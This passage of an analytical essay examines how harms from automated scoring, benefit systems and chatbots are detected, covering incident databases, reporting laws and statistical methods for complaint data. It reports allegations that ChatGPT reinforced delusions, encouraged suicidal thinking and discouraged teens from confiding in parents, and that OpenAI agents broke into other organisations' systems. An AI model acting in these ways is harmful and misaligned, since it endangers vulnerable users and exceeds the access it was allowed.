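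According to Briefly's summary of the same article, a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July. When staff there re-marked three essays, two scores changed by a point or two and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the problem was over by early August.

Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025) states that software scores essays in grades 3 to 8 first and people check 10% of them. If all the faulty scores were in those grades and the checks were random, people would have read about 140 of the faulty essays. Yet the problem seems to have come to light only when a teacher reported it. A checker who disagrees with one score may attribute the disagreement to ordinary differences in marking.

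There was no public outcry, and most families had no reason to suspect an error. A parent whose child scored zero might assume the child had panicked. But the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to query scores, so staff could compare an essay with its mark. Candidates for the IELTS test, whose faulty marking lasted two years, could not check their answers against their marks.

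Routine checks can find mistakes even without a suspicious teacher. The Texas Tribune reports that an annual review led Texas to correct some test scores, which raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts. The state says that its automated scorer had not marked any of those answers.

### Chatbots and saved conversations

Chatbots usually don't make decisions about their users, but lawsuits over them are a useful comparison because the users keep much of the evidence. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. After he died that April, his father searched his phone and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, many about suicide. The family therefore had evidence of what ChatGPT had told him before any court ordered OpenAI to disclose anything.

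A saved conversation shows what the chatbot said, but not whether the chatbot caused the death. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company relied on the same conversations as the parents. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them must already have been in distress, so some would have come to harm even if the chatbot had no effect.

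A serious injury gives someone a reason to read the conversations. A person whose chatbot encourages a delusion may think the chatbot is the only one who understands him, so a relative often has to notice the problem. If he recovers after a bad month, or if a patient follows poor medical advice and gets better anyway, perhaps nobody ever reads the conversations.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company, and British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that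 ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally let them challenge misleading safety claims without proving what caused each injury, the hardest question in the Raines' case. States have succeeded with such laws before. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over the effects of its social media platforms on teenagers.

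OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules that cover the whole industry. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or similar purposes, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it. But the lawsuits are about unusual users, and a low average can include a few very heavy users. If 99 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends five hours, the average is still under 13 minutes.

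### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with the slower ones. "Harmed together" means that many people suffered the harm at the same time or place and could easily find each other. Unless otherwise noted, the last column gives the time from the first harm until the operator dropped or corrected the practice, or a court ruled against it. The claims about chatbots, nH Predict and Workday are still allegations.

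| Case | Did people know? | Had a comparison? | Could afford to act? | Harmed together? | Who exposed it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Students, schools, press | 4 days |
| IB grades | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Same day, many countries | Students, parents, Norwegian authorities | Under 8 weeks, in part |
| Massachusetts essays | Not of the fault | School staff did | Querying a score was cheap | No | A teacher | About 3 weeks after she or he noticed |
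| IELTS marking | Not of the fault | No | Had no reason to | No | The operator | 2 years |
| Chatbots | Users did, relatives often not | Saved conversations | Some families | No | Relatives, then states | Suits within months of some deaths |
| MiDAS | Often too late | Own wage records | Few | No | Advocates, reporters, auditors | 2 years |
| Robodebt | Of the debt, often not the averaging | Old payslips, if kept | Few | No | Claimants, legal aid lawyers | 4 years |
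| Dutch childcare benefit | Of the demand, not the risk score | Rarely | Few | Some, through one agency | A lawyer, journalists, two MPs | Over 5 years |
| TOEIC | Of the accusation | Rarely | Some, at great cost | By test centre | Students, a charity, auditors | Disputed after 12 years |
| Post Office Horizon | Of the shortfall, not the bugs | No, the logs were secret | Few until the group case | No | Branch managers | About 20 years |
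| nH Predict | Of the denial, rarely the tool | Their doctor's opinion | Few | No | Patients' families | Undecided 3 years after the suit |
| Workday | Of the rejection, not the tool | Rarely | Few | No | One applicant | Undecided nearly 4 years after the suit |

In the three quickest corrections, someone could soon compare the result with an independent judgement of the same work or pupil. Political influence probably explains why the A-level grades lasted days instead of weeks, but it doesn't seem necessary for a quick correction. In Massachusetts, one teacher was enough to prompt a correction that was easy to make and didn't embarrass a minister. Knowing about the harm and having a lot at stake are clearly not enough, because the TOEIC students had both, but few could prove whose voice was on the recording.

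A dozen chosen cases can only suggest causes. Several of the entries are debatable, and the features tend to occur together. The A-level students had nearly all of them as well as an easy remedy, so their case can't show which one mattered most. The table also includes only cases that became public. If a fault hit thousands of people on one day and still went unnoticed, even though each of them had a good comparison, it would be strong evidence against this explanation, but nobody would have known to include it.

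## What AI incident databases record and miss

Every case in that comparison became public. Researchers and journalists who count such cases mostly use two collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both collections consist mainly of news reports.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit articles, such as a news story about a wrongful arrest, through a web form. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues report that by spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of these submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors submit what they happen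 to read, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most contributors have submitted only one report and that the most prolific are current or former editors. Much of the record therefore depends on what a few people read.

The OECD monitor takes clusters of news articles from a news platform, each about one AI-related event, and uses a language model to classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of harms. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

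The AI Incident Database also covers near-harms, so a self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone could be an incident there and a hazard in the OECD monitor. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors keep a separate list of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected.

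Duplication, rather than a difference in definitions, is part of the reason the monitor has six times as many incidents. Its software groups related articles only within a rolling four-day window, so an arrest in March, a lawsuit in June and a settlement the next year can become three entries. It also lets through general articles about a trend. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both collections with a third, the AIAAIC repository, then merged duplicates and removed reports in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the monitor alone had listed that spring.

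Counting entries is also a poor way to measure harm. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which has more than 40,000 recognised victims. It has two entries for separate crashes in March 2026, in which delivery robots reportedly hit bus shelters in Chicago.

Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, give the Dutch case as an example of this problem. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. A separate entry for each family would show the scale better, but the editors rarely have the information to write one. Harms spread thinly across a whole society are even harder to record, because there may be no identifiable victim.

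### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass through before it appears in a database. The table shows how they apply to a claimant whose benefit was wrongly cut by an automated system.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the claimant's case can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm occurred | She assumes that the rules have changed |
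| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | She blames a caseworker or herself |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Staff log her call as a general enquiry |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Her file never leaves the agency |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | Only a local paper covers it, in Dutch |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor decides that a fixed formula isn't AI |

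A case can pass all six filters without a complaint or a lawsuit, for example if a journalist obtains the agency's records. But small differences at each filter multiply into a large distortion. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, about 53% of cases reach the database. If another has a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do. The first kind would appear about 34 times as often as the second even if both were equally common.

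Incident databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to be heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Discrimination cases that people pursue in court have a moderate chance of being recorded. The harms least likely to be recorded include those from a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, if nobody ever notices the pattern. This ranking is the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what the databases contain.

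Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, sorts its new entries by type every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 entries added from February to April, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 from May to July. Of these 257 entries, 49 were mainly about scams, often with a faked video of a celebrity or doctor. Only 15 were in the groups for policing, public services and institutional decisions, and those 15 include a military strike and wrongful bans from the chat platform Discord. None of the entries from February to April was about a refused benefit or medical claim, although insurers on HealthCare.gov deny tens of millions of claims a year. Many of those denials are harmless or involve no AI, but at least some probably belong in the database.

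Records of harm to children are similarly skewed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The main harm to the child was sexualisation or sexual exploitation in 447 incidents, about a third, and addiction or compulsive use in 79.

When fake nude images of schoolgirls spread among their classmates, parents and police soon hear of them, as happened in the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023. But a child who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot may never do anything a newspaper would report. Jiao and colleagues therefore say their ranking shows which harms are reported publicly, not which are most common.

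### How a count can rise while software gets safer

The number of entries depends on three things:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

Exposure is the number of decisions or conversations that could have caused the harm. The harm rate is the share that did, and the share recorded is the fraction of those harms that pass all six filters. The table uses invented figures for software that checks benefit claims, with one entry for each recorded case.

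| Year | Decisions | Harm rate | People harmed | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2 | 4 million | 0.5% | 20,000 | 0.2% | 40 |
| 3 | 4 million | 1% | 40,000 | 0.05% | 20 |

Between the first and second years, the number of entries quadruples even though each claimant's risk halves. The number of people harmed still doubles, because the agency uses the software four times as often. In the third year, the risk returns to its first-year level, but the number of entries falls by half because journalists are covering another story. Someone who could see only the last column would wrongly conclude that the software became less safe in the second year and safer in the third.

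The share recorded can change for reasons unrelated to harm. The AI Incident Database gained 101 entries in the three months to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), compared with the 148 in the three months to July 2026. At least 15 of those 148 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched the local press. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching and do not measure how often harm occurred.

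The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This share adjusts for growth in media attention but not for growth in AI use. If newspapers published twice as many articles about AI company profits, the share would fall even if people were no safer.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where an AI incident database can be checked against a better record. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and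 0 is none. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.2.

The comparison makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. Its incidents included some involving Teslas under human supervision and some from tests outside California, neither of which the state's collision reports cover. Newspapers also have good reason to ignore a scraped bumper, so the database may track serious crashes better than these figures suggest. Still, nobody could have told from its entries whether collisions were becoming more or less common.

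The state's mileage figures also made it possible to calculate an incident rate, which the database alone could not provide. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Chance could easily explain the fall (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

Even an informal claim about a trend can reach a wide audience. Abraham and colleagues recall that a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* article with a headline citing a "study" reported that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale.

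### Estimating harm in conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations US users had with chatbots seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the exposure), and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them (the total harm). They used both estimates to calculate the harm rate. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

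Only six of the 12 entries described individual people. Three were about safety tests and three were general stories, such as an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers then estimated how many such conversations there had been:

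1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. That gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which was OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. Added up, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
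4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share with an undesired response, based on OpenAI's tests of its models. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
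| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries per million harmful conversations | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

The change in harm per conversation should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57 with these rounded figures, not 3/1.7 as the paper prints it. By this estimate, each conversation was a little over half as likely to go wrong in 2025 as in 2024, although the total number that went wrong rose by two-thirds.

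The paper does not estimate the share of harmful conversations recorded, but dividing the entries by the harmful conversations roughly shows how it changed. Entries rose sixfold (3 × 0.56 × 3.6) because the number of conversations tripled, the share that were harmful fell to 0.56 times its earlier level, and a harmful conversation became 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry. The last change was the largest factor. The comparison is rough because several entries describe something other than a single conversation, but the increase is plausible after a year of prominent lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

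The estimate depends on some large assumptions. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, but the researchers applied it to both years and to every chatbot. Teenagers on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, may behave quite differently from the average ChatGPT user. OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so the models probably did better in ordinary ones. An undesired response also doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

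The apparent improvement depends entirely on those tests, so the estimate isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer. Because the researchers kept the harmful share at 60% until July 2025, the whole fall comes from the last five months of that year. If the newer models had been no better than the old ones, there would have been about 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million. Using their model, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation did not, a 10% chance that harm per conversation rose, and a 32% chance that the data were too uncertain to say.

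Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there were still tens of thousands of harmful conversations a year, while the database had only a dozen entries.

### Why companies rarely add to the record

Companies know far more about their own failures than journalists do, but they contribute very little to incident databases. Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have marked reports that contain a response to an incident. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found 163 marked reports, spread across 48 of the incidents. Only five were official statements that the company had volunteered. One of these was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the other 158 reports recorded what victims, politicians or other outsiders had said, or what a spokesperson had told a journalist.

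Richards and colleagues found only one response from a government body that had harmed members of the public. It described how Detroit's police would change their use of face recognition after three false arrests and a lawsuit. Other agencies may have responded without anyone sending the response to the database, so the count partly depends on what contributors noticed. Still, it gives little reason to hope that public bodies will fill the gaps themselves.

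In the United States, publicly traded companies must tell investors about important risks. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these warnings covered the harms in incident databases. For 1,901 incidents, they compared the company's filings before the event with its next regular filing. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk in either. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

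The study counted a general warning about a type of risk as a match, which favored the companies. For instance, an incident in which Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die counted as a match because Alphabet's filings mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

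These filings are meant to protect investors, so a harm belongs in them only if it threatens the company's finances. They are even less useful for finding wrongly cut benefits, because government agencies have no shareholders to warn. Of the 9,001 incidents in the combined collection, 6,771 involved no company that files such reports.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that an injured person's lawyer would ask a court to obtain a candid internal account of what went wrong. Documenting failures well may therefore make a company easier to sue. He suggests that company lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but the public and the injured person would know no more than before.

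### Would mandatory reporting catch a wrongly cut benefit?

Several laws now require developers to report certain incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, Article 73 requires developers of listed high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 presumably has little practical effect yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI built into certain regulated products until 2 August 2028.

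Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits, but whether a wrongly cut benefit must be reported depends on the system and the mistake. The Act's definition of AI generally leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. Robodebt only averaged people's income, so if a similar system in Europe created false debts, they would probably not have to be reported, however many there were.

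The Dutch childcare case is a better candidate for a serious incident. The tax office's risk model learned from data, and its unlawful use of nationality could count as a breach of fundamental rights. But someone at the tax office or the developer would first have had to recognise the discrimination, which the data protection authority established only years later. If a model miscalculated a family's income and they lost their rent money, that would probably not be a serious incident, though it might become one if someone fell seriously ill after going without medicine.

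A report would not necessarily make the case public either. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that no one is required to combine or publish them. Article 72 requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, but sets no method for analysing what they find.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, would not help the claimant. They apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but the laws deal with catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Deloitte's Medicaid systems fall outside both laws. Even if a caseworker asked ChatGPT whether to stop someone's benefit and followed a wrong answer, OpenAI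 would not have to report it.

Broader reporting laws would still depend on organizations noticing the harm. California's collision reports work fairly well because a company will almost always notice when its car hits something. When software wrongly cuts a benefit, the agency's records may show only a closed case. Staff may also fail to report harm they have recorded, as US hospitals did with most of the events they were required to report.

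H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "incident" and "hazard" and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because agencies already know how to collect reports of them and companies object less. He is probably right about what can pass, but his plan would delay the reporting of wrongly cut benefits.

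### What the databases are good for

McGregor began work on the database in 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators study each accident so that other airlines can avoid a similar one. Richards and colleagues accept the common criticism that the database falls short of this aim. An aviation investigator can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, but a news story seldom contains enough technical detail for an engineer to find the fault.

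The entries can still warn people who buy or use a system that a failure has happened before. In 2026 the editors added three cases in which American police had allegedly arrested the wrong person after a face recognition error. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in Maryland in 2021 and Robert Dillon in Florida in 2024, and a Tennessee woman spent months in jail in 2025 over a fraud in North Dakota. A police chief who read these entries could not reasonably treat the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit as a one-off mistake, even without knowing how often such arrests happen.

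The databases also provide a minimum count of harms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that harm is so under-reported that even a collection with some duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound for most types. That bound should be treated with some care, because an entry requires only an allegation, and some allegations turn out to be false. Most of the 2025 minimum for conversations about suicide came from software that estimated how many people two general stories referred to, with a range of about 10,000 to 110,000. A minimum based on individual cases that someone can check is more convincing, even if it is much lower.

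People who have been harmed can also use individual entries in incident databases. Two entries concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that allegedly contributed to one patient's stroke in 2022 and another's in 2023. A patient who has a stroke during such an operation may think she was unlucky or her surgeon made a mistake. If she or her lawyer finds the entries, they will know which system to ask about and which other patients to contact.

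## What complaints, and their absence, can prove

Many developers argue that the way to make a system safe is to release it gradually, watch for problems and fix them. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, and at first held back its GPT-2 language model out of caution. It now expects steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Some experience supports this view. After opening GPT-3 to developers in 2020, OpenAI found that people often misused it in ways other than those it had feared most. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks.

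The argument needs four premises:

1. The early harms are small enough to accept.
2. Harm produces a signal that reaches the developer.
3. The developer reads the signal correctly and fixes the problem.
4. The lessons still apply to the next system.

OpenAI is cautious about the last premise. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive, and says it may limit riskier models to trusted users or closed settings. Altman has defended the first premise, arguing that the world should tolerate some scams, hacks and other misuse because the benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). But nobody can judge whether the early harms are acceptable without knowing roughly how many there are, so even this premise depends on harms being detected.

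Some harms can be detected without a complaint. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of several organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and a company can find that kind of intrusion in its logs. A chatbot's developer can search conversations for trouble, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. A benefits agency can look up any decision its software has made, but a wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one in the records. Unless someone rechecks the decision, the agency will learn of the error only if the person it harmed reports it.

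### How much silence proves

Suppose a system harms H people and each of them reports it with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − r)^H

The appeal rate on HealthCare.gov, about 0.3%, is a low example of r. The table compares two possibilities that start out equally likely: the system harms the number of people shown, or it harms nobody. It assumes that only people who were harmed complain.

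| People harmed | Chance that nobody complains | Probability that the system is harmful, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 49% |
| 100 | 74% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Less than one in a trillion | Practically zero |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. A harmless system is certain to draw no complaints, so for 100 people harmed the calculation is 0.74 / (0.74 + 1), or 43%. A lack of complaints barely changes the odds of a fault that harms 100 people, but it is strong evidence against one that harms 1,000.

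As a rule of thumb, the absence of complaints is good evidence against a fault only if the fault would have harmed at least 3/r people, where r is the reporting rate. With 3/r people harmed, the chance of receiving no complaints is about 5%. The threshold is 100 people at a reporting rate of 3%, 1,000 at 0.3%, and about 8,600 at the lowest rate Raval found for consumer fraud.

The absence of complaints is weakest as evidence early in a gradual release, when few people have used the system and the developer has to decide whether to expand it. Suppose a new system harms 1% of the people it makes decisions about, and 0.3% of those harmed complain. A trial on 10,000 people harms 100 of them, and there is a 74% chance that none complains. If the developer then extends the system to a million people, it harms 10,000, of whom about 30 complain. The developer learns of the fault only after the expansion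 that the trial was supposed to justify. The trial would have needed about 100,000 people for a 95% chance of at least one complaint.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to report, which makes silence look like stronger evidence than it is. If nobody can recognise the harm, everyone stays silent for the same reason. The two-year marking fault in the IELTS test was close to this. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that nobody affected could recognise the harm. The chance of silence is then at least 20%, even if the system harms a million people. If harm and no harm seemed equally likely at the start, silence can never lower the probability of harm below about 17% (0.2 / 1.2). The only remedy is to find out whether people could have noticed the harm, because waiting longer or adding more users doesn't lower this limit.

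Mistaken complaints weaken the evidence from complaints, but they don't weaken the evidence from silence if they are equally common with and without a fault. Suppose a harmless system attracts an average of three mistaken complaints a month, and a system that harms 1,000 people attracts those plus three genuine ones. If complaints arrive at random and the probability of harm starts at 50%, six complaints in a month raise it to only about 76%. Three would lower it to about 28%, though someone who received them might well see them as a bad sign.

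Large operators always receive some complaints. If an agency normally receives 500 a month, chance alone will typically move that number by about 22 in either direction. A rise of 45 would stand out, but if 0.3% of the people harmed complain, a new fault would have to harm about 15,000 people to cause it. A month with the usual number of complaints is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a month with none.

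### Looking at who complains

The mix of people who complain can reveal a fault that the total number of complaints does not show. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* develops a method that compares a group's share of the reports about a system with its share of the people the system affects. If people over sixty make up 20% of a lender's applicants but send 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

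Over-representation could mean that the lender treats older applicants worse or that they complain more readily. The link between the two takes a few steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its members' chance of reporting divided by the average person's chance.
2. A group's chance of reporting equals its rate of harm multiplied by its number of reports per harm. (Reports per harm includes mistaken reports, so a group that often complains without cause has a high figure.)
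3. Dividing the group's figures by the average for the whole population gives

over-representation = relative harm × relative reporting

The researchers assume that no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, its relative harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. In the example, the lender would be harming applicants over sixty at least 40% more often than the average applicant. This result doesn't depend on the actual reporting rate, which could be 30% or 0.3%.

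The method can miss a group that is harmed more than average but reports less. By the same equation, if the lender harms a group at twice the average rate and the group sends half the average number of reports per harm, its over-representation is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For example, if disabled applicants are 20% of the population and suffer 40% of the harm, they would send 20% of the reports, and the figures would look normal. This could easily happen, given the evidence that people in poorer areas complain less.

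When the comparison flags a group, an analyst can trust the result if she assumes that the group doesn't report problems much more readily than others. If it doesn't flag the group, she has to assume that the group doesn't report much less readily, which is usually hard to defend for people on benefits. The comparison also misses a fault that harms every group equally, because no group is then over-represented.

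The groups don't have to be demographic. The paper suggests grouping patients by the batch their medicine came from, and a benefits agency could similarly group claimants by office or software version. This would avoid part of the problem with unequal reporting, because claimants who don't know about the software have little reason to complain more readily about one version than another.

### Testing as the reports arrive

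An administrator who wants to catch a problem early will check the figures after every report. An ordinary significance test then produces far too many false alarms, because each check has a small chance of raising one, and someone who keeps checking for long enough is almost certain to get one. The paper uses sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

One of these tests works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and the test checks whether it sends more than twice that share, or 20%, of the reports. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. His money is multiplied by 1.8 if it does and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, he breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If it sends fewer, he loses money on average.

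A gambler who can't expect to make a profit has at most a 10% chance of ever turning £1 into £10, however long he plays. The administrator can therefore raise the alarm when the gambler reaches £10 and keep the risk of a false alarm to 10%. If the group sends half of the reports, the gambler reaches £10 after about 13 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

Testing many groups at once creates another risk of false alarms, since one of them may look over-represented by luck. The test corrects for this by dividing the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the gambler needs £290 instead of £10, but because his money grows exponentially, he needs only about 32 reports instead of 13. Small groups are a bigger problem, because if a system harms two groups equally often, the test will usually take longer to flag the smaller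 one.

### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried their method on reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after Covid-19 vaccination from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. Doctors and manufacturers must report some cases to VAERS, and other reports are voluntary. The researchers replayed the reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex.

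Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the type of test and on whether it required the group to be over-represented by a factor of 2, 2.5 or 3. This would have happened between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed after 241 to 612 reports, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Doctors had noticed individual cases early in 2021, but the studies that confirmed young men as the most affected group came later.

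This is an impressive result from a few dozen reports, but the researchers had some advantages. They already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for. A doctor had usually diagnosed it, whereas a wrongly refused claimant has to work out that the software was at fault. The researchers also had government figures on who had received the vaccine, although they had to estimate how many were young men by combining separate figures for age and sex. The test that raised an alarm after 34 reports only approximately limits the risk of false alarms. The betting test needed 61 to 80 reports.

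The second trial is closer to automated decisions. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US mortgage lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to her income. Since no reporting system existed, the researchers simulated three versions of one. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In the second, everyone who was refused reported, and in the third, those in the worst financial position were the most likely to report.

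When the betting test looked for groups over-represented by a factor of 1.2, it raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports. The groups it flagged had suffered the harm at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate. It raised the alarm soonest when most of the people reporting had poor finances, but the group it flagged in that case was somewhat less badly affected. Raising the required factor to 1.8 increased the average wait to between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

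The simulation used optimistically high reporting rates, with a 10% chance of reporting even for the applicants least likely to do so. At a rate of 0.3%, collecting 638 reports would take about 213,000 refusals, more than the number of people in the dataset. The simulation also made reporting depend on an applicant's finances, not directly on her race, age or sex. It therefore didn't test the most worrying case, in which the group that suffers most reports least. Some of the refusals counted as harm may have been justified, because low debts don't guarantee a good credit history.

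### Building a channel for reports

The test needs many reports about the same system, which incident databases don't provide. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) proposes a permanent reporting channel for each system. Anyone the system affects could report a bad experience, the administrator would analyse the reports together as they came in, and certain patterns would trigger action.

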